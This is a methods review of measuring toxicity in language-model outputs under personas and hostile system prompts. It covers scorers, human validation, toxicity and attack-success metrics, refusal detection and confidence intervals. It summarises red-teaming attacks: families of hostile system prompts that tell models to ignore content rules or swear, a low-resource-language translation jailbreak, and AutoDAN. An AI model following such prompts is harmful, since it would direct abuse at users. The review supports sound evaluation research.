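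| **Llama Guard and ShieldGemma**, safety classifiers from Meta and Google | Breaches of a written policy that the user supplies | Anyone can download them | The weights are fixed, but results depend on the wording of the policy |
| **A general language model as judge** | Whatever its prompt asks for | Depends on the model | Fixed only if the model version, prompt and settings are |
| **The judge in a jailbreak benchmark** | Usually whether a reply is harmful or unsafe | Depends on the model | Fixed only if the model version, prompt and settings are |

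Detoxify is the easiest substitute for Perspective, but it has many of the same faults because it was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets. Hartmann and colleagues note that it covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen, and that, according to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. It would probably score a pirate persona's swearing as toxic. A safety classifier such as Llama Guard can in principle avoid this, because the experimenter can write a policy that exempts swearing that isn't aimed at anyone. But two teams that write different policies are then using different scorers, even if both report results from "Llama Guard".

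Language models did well as judges of toxicity in the most relevant recent comparison. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had 15 people rate each of 521 sentences for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 7. Ten models then rated the same sentences, each with three prompts and four numerical scales, making 120 designs. The judges' average rating differed from the human average by 0.16 points, while Perspective's was 0.82 points below the human average and Detoxify's was 1.03 points below.

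The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff rescaled the classifiers' scores from 0–1 to 1–7, but those scores estimate the probability that readers will object to a text, not how toxic it is. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about immigration on X, gives this difference as its main reason for using a language model instead of Perspective. The judges were also less accurate on single sentences than on average, because overrating one sentence cancels out underrating another. In 83% of the designs, the typical error on a sentence was more than half a point. The test sentences were ones Grok 4.1 had been told to write at various levels of toxicity, rather than replies from a role-play.

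The design of the judge also affected its ratings. Judges that used a scale from −3 to 3 overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, probably because 0 suggests "neutral" and not the middle of the scale. Longer prompts with example ratings reduced the average bias from 0.21 points to 0.12. The choice of model mattered more than the scale or the prompt. Yet Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of text-generation papers which found that fewer than 8% of the studies that used a model as judge had checked its ratings against human ratings.

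Jailbreak benchmarks report good agreement between their judges and people on whether a reply is safe, which is a different question from whether it is toxic. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), native speakers labelled replies as safe or unsafe under the same written policy as the judge. Their agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. These high figures don't show that the judge can recognise rudeness, and it might well label as safe a refusal that insults the user.

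The judge should also come from a different model family than the models under test. In *Say It Differently* (2025), two experts labelled replies to the harmful requests in HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark. The judge Qwen2.5-72B matched their labels better than GPT-4.1 did. The study still used GPT-4.1 for its main experiments because the models under test included other Qwen models, which a Qwen judge might have favoured. Both judges were reliable on openly harmful replies but less reliable on others.

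### When the judge has a persona

A judge is a language model with a prompt, so a persona can change its verdicts too. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues gave models personas from a collection of 200,000 and had them answer a political questionnaire in character. They kept the personas with the most extreme answers and had the models judge the same material in each of these personas. The University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026) reports that the study has since appeared in a journal.

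Personas barely changed the models' overall accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B, for instance, classified 80.8% of 10,000 statements correctly without a persona and 81.3% with one. But the persona's politics affected how many statements a model labelled as hate speech. Llama 3.1 70B gave that label to 31.5% of statements with personas from the authoritarian right and 36.7% with personas from the libertarian left.

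The differences were larger for 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all of which human annotators had labelled hateful. With right-wing personas, Llama 3.1 70B flagged 76% of the attacks on right-wingers but only 41% of the attacks on left-wingers. With left-wing personas, it flagged 63% of the attacks on right-wingers and 61% of those on left-wingers. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did not show this pattern, and flagged more attacks on both sides when it had a left-wing persona.

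An earlier experiment by the same group, *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025), found that political personas made very little difference to the detection of hateful memes. It covered only one model and one task, so the later study is better evidence. However, that study used extreme personas to maximize contrast, and few experimenters would deliberately give their judge a similar one.

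Some researchers assign ordinary personas to a judge, hoping it will rate text as a particular group would. Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi (2026), in *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling*, tested this against the ratings of eight groups defined by race and gender. Telling the model to imagine being a member of a group, such as an Asian man, usually brought its labels closer to that group's. The labels moved further from the group's for Hispanic women, because models with a persona tended to call fewer posts offensive, and Hispanic women had rated the most posts offensive. No single way of writing the persona worked best for every model and group.

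For a framing study, the simplest precaution is to give the judge no persona. But if the judge reads the whole conversation, it also reads the system prompt that told the tested model to be spiteful, and this could affect its verdict too. Having the judge score a few hundred replies with and without showing it that system prompt would reveal whether it does.

### Disagreement among human raters

Human ratings are the standard for judging all these scorers, but people often disagree about toxicity. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), raters disagreed in some way on 85% of comments. Even when they all found a comment toxic, they could differ over whether it was a threat or an insult. Their experience of harassment also affected their ratings.

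When raters disagree with one another about toxicity, no scorer can agree closely with all of them. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of raters and, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.49 for the people who rated model output for Welbl and colleagues. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, it was 0.68 for toxicity and 0.86 for how positive or negative a sentence was.

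Annotators disagree partly because they find different things offensive, and a single label hides this. Many classifiers have been trained on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, where each label records only whether a majority of annotators thought the comment toxic, according to TensorFlow's description of the dataset. A comment that just over half of them found toxic gets the same label as one they all found toxic. *DICES Dataset* (2023) avoids this by keeping the individual ratings from a large, demographically varied group of raters, who assessed the safety of conversations between people and chatbots. It is useful practice material for a judge, though safety is broader than toxicity.

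### Validating a scorer

A scorer that works on forum comments may fail on replies from a chatbot playing a villain. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) recommends checking a model judge against human judgments for each model, prompt and setting. The same advice makes sense for classifiers. The following procedure runs this check on a study's own replies.

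1. **Write the rating question first.** Decide whether raters will see only the reply or the conversation as well. In *A Study Towards Contextual Understanding of Toxicity in Online Conversations*, people judged more comments toxic when they could see the context. Role-play can have the opposite effect, because an insult looks milder beside a request for it. It helps to ask two questions, one about whether the words would be toxic if sent to a stranger and one about whether they are toxic to this user.

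2. **Sample replies from every condition and every range of scores.** A random sample of a polite model's replies would contain hardly any high scores, so Welbl and colleagues deliberately picked more of them and then weighted the results to compensate. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 of 10,000 replies score above the threshold and 9,800 below it. Raters read 100 from each group and find 60 toxic replies among the high scores and 2 among the low ones. Scaled up, that is 120 toxic replies above the threshold and 196 below it, or 3.2% of the total. The scorer reported 2%, and it missed more toxic replies than it caught. The estimate is rough, since 2 in 100 is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, so it's worth having people read many more of the low-scoring replies.

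3. **Include the difficult kinds of role-play.** These include swearing that insults nobody, abuse from one fictional character to another, polite prejudice, and refusals that repeat the offensive request. If the sample contains too few of them, add more and weight them in the same way.

4. **Get at least three independent ratings of each reply.** Hide the scores and the name of the condition, keep each person's rating, and record relevant facts about the raters. Reading abuse for hours is unpleasant, so raters should be able to stop or switch to other work, as they could in the DeepMind study.

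5. **Compare the scorer's agreement with the raters' own.** Raw percentages can mislead. If 95% of replies are harmless, a scorer that calls everything harmless agrees with people 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0. Correlation can mislead too, since a judge that rates every reply two points too high still correlates perfectly with the raters. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable chatbot behaviour, is a good model to follow. Its judge agreed with individual raters at a kappa of 0.71, and the raters agreed with one another at 0.76. Agreement between two model judges is no substitute, because they may make the same mistakes.

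6. **Calculate the errors separately for each condition.** Imagine that a scorer wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies at baseline and 15% when the model is playing a pirate. If every reply is in fact harmless, the study will report a rise of 13 percentage points that did not happen. Where the error rates differ like this, use the weighted human ratings to estimate the rate in each condition, or choose another scorer.

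7. **Set the threshold on one half of the rated sample and test it on the other.** Choosing and testing it on the same replies makes the scorer look better than it is.

8. **Record everything needed to repeat the scoring.** This means the scorer's version, the date, the threshold and, for a judge, the full prompt, rating scale and settings. Save the replies as well as their scores. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that long-running leaderboards keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. A study that lasts several months can do the same, and if those scores change, it should rescore all of its replies.

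## Turning scores and refusals into a rate

Once every reply has a toxicity score and a label recording whether it is a refusal, the experimenter has to reduce thousands of scores and labels to a few numbers. Several methods are reasonable, and the same change in behaviour can look like a twofold or a ninefold rise depending on which one is used.

Suppose a chatbot receives requests to say something nasty about accountants. By default it refuses 80% of them, and 10% of the answers it does give are toxic. When it speaks as a spiteful persona, it refuses only 10% of the requests, and 20% of its answers are toxic.

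### Six metrics

Let n be the number of test prompts and k the number of outputs for each, so there are nk outputs in all. An output counts as toxic here if it scores 0.5 or more.

| Metric | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Mean toxicity** | Sum of all scores ÷ nk | How high does an output score on average? |
| **Toxic share** | Outputs scoring 0.5 or more ÷ nk | How often is a single output toxic? |
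| **Expected maximum toxicity** | Sum of each prompt's highest score ÷ n | How high does the worst of k outputs score? |
| **Toxicity probability** (original meaning) | Prompts with at least one output scoring 0.5 or more ÷ n | How often do k tries produce something toxic? |
| **Response rate** | Outputs that are not refusals ÷ nk | How often does the model answer? |
| **Attack success rate** | Harmful requests with at least one success in the allowed attempts ÷ n | How often does an attacker get what they want? |

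Suppose that the chatbot's refusals score 0.05, its civil answers 0.2 and its toxic answers 0.8. The experimenter draws 25 independent outputs for each prompt, and all prompts are equally provocative.

| Metric | Default | Persona | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 20% | 90% | 4.5 |
| Toxic share of answers | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| Toxic share of all outputs | 2% | 18% | 9 |
| Mean toxicity of all outputs | 0.09 | 0.29 | 3.2 |
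| Expected maximum toxicity | 0.44 | 0.80 | 1.8 |
| Toxicity probability | 40% | 99% | 2.5 |

The toxic share of all outputs is the response rate multiplied by the toxic share of answers, which gives 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 by default and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 with the persona. The chance that a single request produces a toxic output therefore rises ninefold, because the model answers 4.5 times as often and its answers are twice as likely to be toxic.

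The toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of a prompt's k outputs is toxic. If each output has a probability p of being toxic, the chance that all k are harmless is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the toxicity probability is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For the default model, with p = 0.02 and k = 25, this is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or 40%. The ratio between the persona's toxicity probability and the default's falls as the number of outputs grows, from 9 with one output per prompt to about 6.5 with five, 2.5 with 25 and 1.15 with 100, because with enough tries the default model usually produces something toxic too.

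Expected maximum toxicity also rises with the number of outputs. When Gehman and colleagues had GPT-2 write without any prompt, its expected maximum was 0.44 over 25 outputs and 0.65 over 100. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) found that the classifier Detoxify gives very different toxic texts almost identical scores near the ceiling of 1, so two hostile framings can have the same expected maximum even if one produces much worse abuse.

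### One name for several quantities

Gehman and colleagues introduced the original toxicity probability, with 25 outputs per prompt. Wang and colleagues kept it in *DecodingTrust*, as did the detoxification studies *Whispering Experts* (2024) and *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025).

Kini and colleagues use the same name for the share of single outputs that score 0.5 or more. Their "expected toxicity" is the mean score, not an expected maximum. For one small model under neutral system prompts, the share was 7.3% and the mean was 11.9%. The mean was higher because it also includes the scores of outputs below the threshold.

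You can't tell which meaning of "toxicity probability" a study uses just from the fact that it drew 25 outputs per prompt. *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) drew 25 and defines it as the fraction of outputs that score above 0.5. By that definition, the invented chatbot's default behaviour would have a toxicity probability of 2% rather than 40%.

The text of *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* gives another definition of toxicity probability, the average score expressed as a percentage. But the percentages in its results table can't be averages. For Gemma 7B on provocative prompts, the table lists a toxicity probability of 98.41% and an expected maximum score of 0.84, and an average can't exceed the maximum. All seven percentages for harmless prompts also match whole numbers of prompts out of 1,200 (20.92% is 251 prompts), so the researchers probably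 counted prompts instead of averaging scores.

The calculation can also change within a single paper. For their 33 system prompts, Wang and colleagues generated one output per test sentence with greedy decoding and averaged the scores. Those averages are not comparable with the worst-of-25 figures elsewhere in *DecodingTrust*.

### How many attempts count as one attack

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual attack success rate is a fraction of goals, not of individual responses. A goal is a harmful request from the test set, and it counts as a success if any attempt passes the judge. If the goal is toxic language, the judge is a 0.5 threshold and there are 25 attempts, the attack success rate is calculated in the same way as the original toxicity probability.

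Comparisons between attacks often ignore the number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study that reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another. The first method had 392 attempts at each request and needed only one to succeed, while the second had a single attempt. A request with a 1% chance of success on each attempt succeeds at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time. The two figures therefore do not show that the first method was more effective per attempt.

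A fair baseline gives the original request as many tries as the attack gets. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 chat model without any jailbreak. With one response per request, none succeeded according to their model judge. With 100 responses per request, at temperature 0.8, half of the requests had at least one success. When the researchers read the responses informally themselves, they put that share at about 42%. Comparing 25 outputs from a persona with one from a baseline would similarly inflate the persona's apparent effect.

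Trying several wordings also adds attempts. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes reporting the gap between the best and the average wording, as a fraction of the best:

(best rate − mean rate) ÷ best rate

If five versions of a hostile system prompt make 4%, 6%, 8%, 12% and 70% of outputs toxic, the best rate is 70%, the mean is 20% and the gap, as a fraction of the best rate, is 0.71. A paper that reported only the 70% would describe one unusual wording more than hostile system prompts in general. The same proposal includes "union coverage", the share of requests on which at least one wording works. It can exceed the best single rate because different wordings may succeed on different requests.

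### Working back from 25 outputs to one

In *DecodingTrust*, 31% of the provocative sentences drew at least one toxic completion in 25 from GPT-4 under the helpful-assistant prompt. If all the sentences were equally provocative, the chance p that someone who asks once gets a toxic output would satisfy 1 − (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.31, so p would be 1 − 0.69^(1/25), or about 1.5%.

But the sentences are not equally provocative. If 10% of them drew a toxic completion half of the time and the rest did so slightly over 1% of the time, the worst-of-25 figure would again be about 31%, but about 6% of single outputs would be toxic. In the extreme case, 31% of sentences always draw toxic text and the others never do, so the rate per output is also 31%. Apart from sampling error, differences between sentences can only push the average above 1.5%, because the most provocative sentences yield many toxic outputs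 but each sentence counts only once in the worst-of-25 figure.

Published figures for GPT-2 fit this pattern. Gehman and colleagues found that 48% of non-toxic prompts produced at least one toxic output in 25. If every prompt were equally likely to produce a toxic output, that would imply a rate of 2.6% per output. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* measured 4.2% directly. The two studies may have used different settings and scorers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

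Chouldechova and colleagues measured the differences between prompts in a jailbreak experiment. They sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models and drew 49 responses to each request under each of 49 combinations of decoding settings. The chance that a single response succeeded stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely for many requests but raised the probability for others from almost zero to slightly above zero, and 49 attempts are enough to make at least one success likely even when the probability per attempt is small.

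An experimenter who has kept every output can count the toxic ones. To predict the results of more attempts than the study made, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models each request's unknown success probability with a beta distribution, a flexible curve over values from 0 to 1. This avoids assuming that every request has the same probability of success.

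### How refusals hide toxicity

In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) ran a toxicity classifier on 154 refusals, and it flagged none of them. If an experimenter counts refusals as non-toxic outputs, a model that refuses often has a low toxicity rate even when its few answers are highly toxic. The invented chatbot's default rate is 2% with refusals counted this way, but one in ten of its answers is toxic.

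Leaving refusals out causes a different problem, because the rate then depends on which requests the model refuses. Suppose that by default a chatbot answers only the mildest 20 of every 100 requests and gives two toxic answers, a rate of 10%. With a persona, it answers the same 20 just as civilly, again with two toxic answers, but it also answers 70 harsher requests, with 16 toxic answers. The rate is now 18 in 90, or 20%. It has doubled even though the replies to the original 20 requests are no harsher. Comparing the two conditions only on the requests answered in both would show this, because the rate on those requests is 10% in each condition.

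The sixfold rise that Deshpande and colleagues reported for ChatGPT personas covers only answers, and they gave the response rate separately. Refusals still affect the result, because they took the highest score among five outputs for each persona and subject, and a model that refuses less often has more chances of a high score. In the invented example, the default model answers an average of one try in five, and the persona answers 4.5. If 10% of answers were toxic in both cases, the share of subjects with a toxic maximum would still rise from 14% to 38%, leaving out subjects on which the model never answered.

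A high response rate does not guarantee toxic answers. In *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025), an automated jailbreak method called AutoDAN drew the fewest refusals of the methods tested, but the replies tended to be much less toxic than those from the other methods. A study that measured toxicity by response rate alone would have ranked AutoDAN too high.

Models can also refuse requests about some groups more often than others. Kashif and colleagues asked three small models about people of different nationalities with mental health conditions. Only Llama 3.1 refused, and it turned down 101 of 120 requests about North Koreans but 53 of 120 about Americans. Removing the refusals before scoring, as many bias studies do, removed this difference. Scoring the refusals as text didn't recover it. With the scorers that could meaningfully distinguish responses, including refusals made the model look less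 biased against North Koreans, since a polite refusal looks unbiased. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the scores of the answers.

### Detecting refusals

Most studies find refusals by searching for set phrases. Deshpande and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it began in one of six ways, such as "I'm sorry," or "I cannot", or contained "language model" or "model language" anywhere. They read 200 responses and found no errors, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The rule suits the way ChatGPT phrased refusals in March 2023.

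Small details in how refusals are counted can change the result. In one of the datasets that Kashif and colleagues tested, 20 of Llama's 91 refusals used a curly apostrophe in "can't", but the search rule had a straight one, so it missed all 20. All of them were about North Koreans, and missing them lowered the ratio of refusals about North Koreans to refusals about the other nationality from 1.76 to 1.15.

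Rules that detect refusals by matching phrases are less reliable under role-play. A model playing a pirate may refuse with "Nay, I'll not speak ill of an honest bookkeeper", which contains none of the listed phrases. A model playing a spiteful character may begin with "Sorry, but only a fool would hire one", an insult that a rule based on openings would classify as a refusal. Such rules then make more errors under the persona than at baseline, and some of those errors remove the most toxic replies from the data.

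Some replies are neither refusals nor proper answers. One jailbreak that Nguyen and colleagues tested translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a model judged whether replies were specific and convincing. They read 50 of the replies from one of the three models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Toxicity tests also need a category for such replies, since repeating an offensive request can produce a high score.

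Kashif and colleagues suggest another category for replies that open with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answer. Under Deshpande and colleagues' rule, a reply such as "As a language model I have no opinions, but accountants are leeches" would count as a refusal.

Phrase lists also vary between studies. The one in *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), which measures refusals across personas, covers only the openings of replies but includes moral objections such as "it is not ethical". *Think Before Refusal* (2025) searches the whole reply for phrases as common as "I don't", then has people check the results, because a model judge might itself refuse. For a persona study, it's sensible to have people label a few hundred replies from each condition and report the rule's misses and false alarms separately.

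### Ratios with a small baseline

A ratio becomes unstable when its baseline is close to zero. In *DecodingTrust*, toxicity probability on harmless sentences rose more than 300-fold for GPT-4 (from 0.3%) and about 80-fold for GPT-3.5 (from 1.2%), although both models ended at or near 100%. About ten sentences at baseline account for almost all of the difference between the ratios.

Chance alone could produce much of that difference. A baseline of 4 in 1,200 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.1% to 0.85%, so the ratio for GPT-4 could be as low as 120 or higher than 1,000. If no baseline output had been toxic, the ratio would be undefined. False alarms also distort the ratio. If a scorer catches all toxic outputs but also flags 1% of harmless ones, the invented chatbot's 2% and 18% become about 3% and 19%, and the ratio falls from 9 to about 6.

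The difference in percentage points is more stable than the ratio, but it doesn't show the starting rate. A rise from 2% to 18% and one from 60% to 76% are both 16 points, though most people would find the first more alarming. Giving both rates lets readers work out the difference or the ratio.

### Uncertainty over prompts and personas

Suppose an experimenter tests the chatbot on 100 prompts with 25 outputs each, and 50 of the 2,500 outputs are toxic. Treating the outputs as independent gives a rate of 2% with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 2.5%. But if two prompts produced all 50 toxic outputs, only two of the 100 prompts provoked toxicity, and another set of 100 might contain none or five such prompts. Applying the usual formula to the 100 per-prompt rates gives an interval about five times as wide, from −0.7% to 4.7%.

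The lower end is impossible because the formula fails with so few toxic prompts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such intervals when there are fewer than a few hundred data points and favours Bayesian models that represent the groups explicitly.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test prompts as a sample from the much larger set that the experimenter could have used. The standard error should therefore come from the variation between prompts, not from pooling all the answers as if they were independent. The same problem arises when questions come in related groups. On one reading test, allowing for the groups tripled the standard error.

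More outputs per prompt help only up to a point. In Miller's analysis, the variance of the overall average is

(variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt ÷ k) ÷ n

Increasing k, the number of answers per prompt, shrinks only the second term, while adding prompts shrinks both. If the prompts' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, going from one answer per prompt to two cuts the variance by a third, and the total reduction can't exceed two thirds however many answers are sampled.

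Because every framing receives the same prompts, the experimenter can calculate the change for each prompt and then the uncertainty of the average change. Miller recommends this paired comparison because prompts that are provocative under one framing tend to be provocative under another. Deshpande and colleagues used an unpaired test, although their personas all spoke about the same subjects. Pairing would probably have narrowed their confidence intervals for the difference between any two personas.

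A bootstrap is a practical way to get an interval for almost any metric. The experimenter randomly draws as many prompts as the original set contains, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the metric. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluations, stresses that all outputs for a prompt must stay together in each draw. Kashif and colleagues bootstrapped this way and found that in one dataset Llama refused requests about North Koreans 2.15 times as often as those about Americans, with an interval from 1.52 to 3.31.

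A claim about a kind of persona requires a sample of personas as well as a sample of outputs. Deshpande and colleagues reported that ChatGPT's toxicity averaged 0.24, with an error of ±0.01, when it was given the persona of a sportsperson. That average covers six people, including Muhammad Ali and Diego Maradona. Thousands of outputs can measure the average for those six very precisely, but they are little help in predicting the toxicity of a seventh. With so few personas, showing each result separately is more honest than putting an interval around the average.

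With more personas, the analysis can allow for variation in both personas and prompts. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested 116 survey questions with up to 2,700 biographical profiles and calculated standard errors that allowed for variation in both. The large effects of political ideology remained statistically significant, but several small effects of race and age did not. Testing many personas also produces false discoveries. If 90 personas had no effect, an average of four or five would still appear significant at the 5% level, so the threshold needs to be corrected for the number of comparisons.

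### What a report must state

- The exact quantity behind each metric's name, including whether the denominator is prompts, outputs or answers.
- The number of test prompts, the number of outputs for each, the decoding settings, and any rule for stopping early. The baseline should have the same number of attempts as the framing.
- The scorer, its version and the date, with the threshold.
- The response rate in every condition, and whether the toxicity rate counts refusals as non-toxic or leaves them out.
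- The rule for detecting refusals, with its error rate in each condition and its treatment of disclaimers and non-answers.
- The rates under both conditions, with their difference, as well as any ratio.
- Confidence intervals, and whether they reflect variation between prompts, personas or both.
- The result for every wording and persona tested, including those that had no effect.
- The score and refusal label of each output, with a record of its prompt and condition, so that other researchers can calculate whichever metric they need.

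## Changing the system prompt

Wang and colleagues ran the best-known experiment with hostile system prompts on versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March 2023, so it is now mostly of historical interest. It is still worth describing in full because later researchers reuse its test prompts and its main result is easy to misread.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

The first test compared the helpful-assistant line alone with the same line followed by the hostile instructions, using both the harmless and the provocative openings. Each opening had 25 continuations of at most 150 tokens, sampled at a temperature of 1. For comparison, Wang and colleagues also ran three sizes of the base model GPT-3 without a system prompt.

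| Model and system prompt | Provocative openings with a toxic output | Expected maximum toxicity, provocative | Harmless openings with a toxic output | Expected maximum toxicity, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3**, none | 100% | 0.84–0.85 | 26–31% | 0.41–0.43 |
| **GPT-3.5**, neutral | 32% | 0.37 | 1.2% | 0.13 |
| **GPT-4**, neutral | 31% | 0.38 | 0.3% | 0.11 |
| **GPT-3.5**, hostile | 98% | 0.86 | 99% | 0.76 |
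| **GPT-4**, hostile | 100% | 0.94 | 100% | 0.91 |

Under the neutral prompt, toxicity depended heavily on the sentence the model had to finish. Under the hostile prompt it hardly did, at least for GPT-4, whose expected maximum was 0.91 for harmless openings and 0.94 for provocative ones. The two models' percentages barely differ because both are close to 100%, but GPT-4's expected maximum is higher on both sets. Since a Perspective score reflects how likely readers are to object, this means readers would be more likely to object to GPT-4's worst outputs, not necessarily that those outputs were crueller.

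Wang and colleagues tested the models with the hostile instructions in both the system prompt and the user's message, and with them in neither. They did not test either place alone, so it is unknown how much the system prompt contributed to the effect, or whether putting the instructions in just one place might have been enough.

The gap matters most for GPT-3.5. Elsewhere in the paper, the team put task instructions in the user's message because of concerns that the system prompt had little influence on GPT-3.5. If those concerns were right, the user's message may have produced most of the effect.

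### Thirty-three hostile wordings

A second experiment compared 33 system prompts, mostly to find out which kinds of wording were most effective. The prompts fell into four families:

- plain instructions, for example to ignore content rules or to swear
- role-play, in which the model takes on an offensive character or speaks as somebody in authority
- reformulated tasks, such as a game that awards points for offensive answers
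- requests to respond as a computer program whose invented rules call for swearing

Wang and colleagues ran each prompt on the provocative openings, this time generating one output per opening, and averaged the toxicity scores. Plain instructions produced the most toxicity. Role-play prompts produced less, possibly because their longer, more intricate instructions were harder to follow. Reformulated tasks and program-style prompts both averaged about 0.6 for GPT-4.

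The most effective prompt for both models was nevertheless a role-play. It combined a named character with an explicit instruction to be offensive, so it belongs to two families. An average for role-play therefore mixes the effect of the character with the effect of any accompanying instructions, and it also depends on which prompts the team happened to write.

The three most effective prompts all told the model to add swear words. Perspective tends to score swearing as toxic even when it insults nobody, which may explain part of these prompts' lead.

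GPT-4 was more toxic than GPT-3.5 on average across the 33 prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 following instructions more closely. The two models were about equally toxic under the neutral prompt, so a test with only that prompt would not have shown the difference.

### More toxic openings, less toxic output

The team also tried to make the openings harder. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 continue the provocative openings, cut the resulting sentences in half, and kept the 1,200 most toxic second halves from each model as new test prompts. The original provocative openings had an average toxicity score of 0.76, compared with 0.92 for the new prompts from GPT-3.5 and 0.96 for those from GPT-4.

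With a neutral system prompt, the more toxic openings drew less toxicity.

| Model, neutral system prompt | Original provocative openings | Openings written by GPT-3.5 | Openings written by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | 32% | 7% | 13% |
| **GPT-4** | 31% | 17% | 19% |

These are the shares of openings that produced at least one toxic output in 25. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the new openings were so obviously offensive that the models refused them more often. This would fit the result for GPT-3, which had no training in refusal and became slightly more toxic on the openings GPT-4 had written. But the paper also concludes that more toxic test prompts are more likely to provoke toxic output, which doesn't fit the conjecture. For the tuned models under a neutral prompt, toxicity rose from harmless to provocative openings, then fell for the most offensive ones.

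The hostile instructions removed this dip. With them, between 96% and 100% of the new openings drew a toxic output, much as before. The apparent effect of the same instructions on GPT-3.5 was therefore 66 percentage points with the original openings and 89 points with the openings it had written. If refusals explain the dip, much of the larger rise came from the model answering prompts it would otherwise have declined. An experiment with very offensive test prompts would then mostly measure this drop in refusals.

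### Reasoning models

Many newer models, called reasoning models, write out intermediate steps before answering, which helps with mathematics and other multi-step problems. In June 2026, Kini and colleagues examined how turning a model into a reasoning model affects its toxicity. They covered three training methods. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces teaches a model to imitate worked solutions. Reinforcement learning rewards it for good results, such as correct answers. Distillation trains a smaller model on the output of a stronger reasoning model.

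Every model received the provocative openings from *DecodingTrust* under neutral, hostile and protective system prompts. Only the system prompt changed, although the user's message always reminded the model to follow it. The scores cover the final output, not the reasoning before it.

| Models | Neutral | Hostile | Protective |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Instruction-tuned originals** (five) | 17.7 | 34.2 | 13.5 |
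| **Fine-tuned on reasoning traces** (three) | 41.9 | 49.2 | 40.9 |
| **Reinforcement learning** (three) | 31.4 | 44.9 | 20.9 |
| **Distilled** (four) | 20.3 | 45.1 | 13.8 |

The figures are average Perspective scores multiplied by 100, not percentages of toxic outputs. Average scores were roughly twice as high with the hostile prompts as with the originals. This is the clearest evidence in either study that a system prompt can raise toxicity when the user's message stays the same.

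The three training methods started from different original models, so comparing every row with the top one is slightly unfair. The next table compares each group of reasoning models only with its own originals, using averages of the results Kini and colleagues give for individual models.

| Training method | Neutral | Hostile | Protective |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuning on traces** | 24.0 → 41.9 | 47.5 → 49.2 | 18.7 → 40.9 |
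| **Reinforcement learning** | 9.7 → 31.4 | 22.7 → 44.9 | 6.8 → 20.9 |
| **Distillation** | 20.0 → 20.3 | 37.7 → 45.1 | 15.6 → 13.8 |

On the matched figures, reinforcement learning raised toxicity slightly more than fine-tuning on traces did under neutral prompts (22 points against 18) and far more under hostile ones, although Kini and colleagues single out fine-tuning as causing the sharpest rise. Unlike reinforcement learning, fine-tuning made the system prompt matter less. Before fine-tuning, the models scored 29 points higher under hostile prompts than under protective ones; afterwards, the difference was 8 points. The smallest fine-tuned model scored 40 under neutral prompts, 43 under hostile ones and 41 under protective ones, so a deployer would gain almost nothing from giving it a protective system prompt.

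Each average covers only three or four models, and individual models differed widely. Hostile prompts raised the score of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 27 to 58 but left Llama 3.1 8B at 8, perhaps because Llama refused. The distilled version of Llama rose from 20 to 50. One reasoning version of the small Qwen3 model rose from 35 to 70, with 80% of its outputs toxic. Another fell from 36 to 29 when told to be offensive.

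The results for reinforcement learning also have a problem. The developers of DeepScaleR, one of the three models in that group, started from the smallest distilled model in the study, not from an instruction-tuned original. DeepScaleR's three scores are all within one point of that distilled model's, so reinforcement learning seems to have added nothing to its toxicity. DeepCoder, a similar model trained on programming problems, has the same starting point and nearly the same scores, though Kini and colleagues cite it as a sign that reinforcement learning itself raises toxicity whatever the subject.

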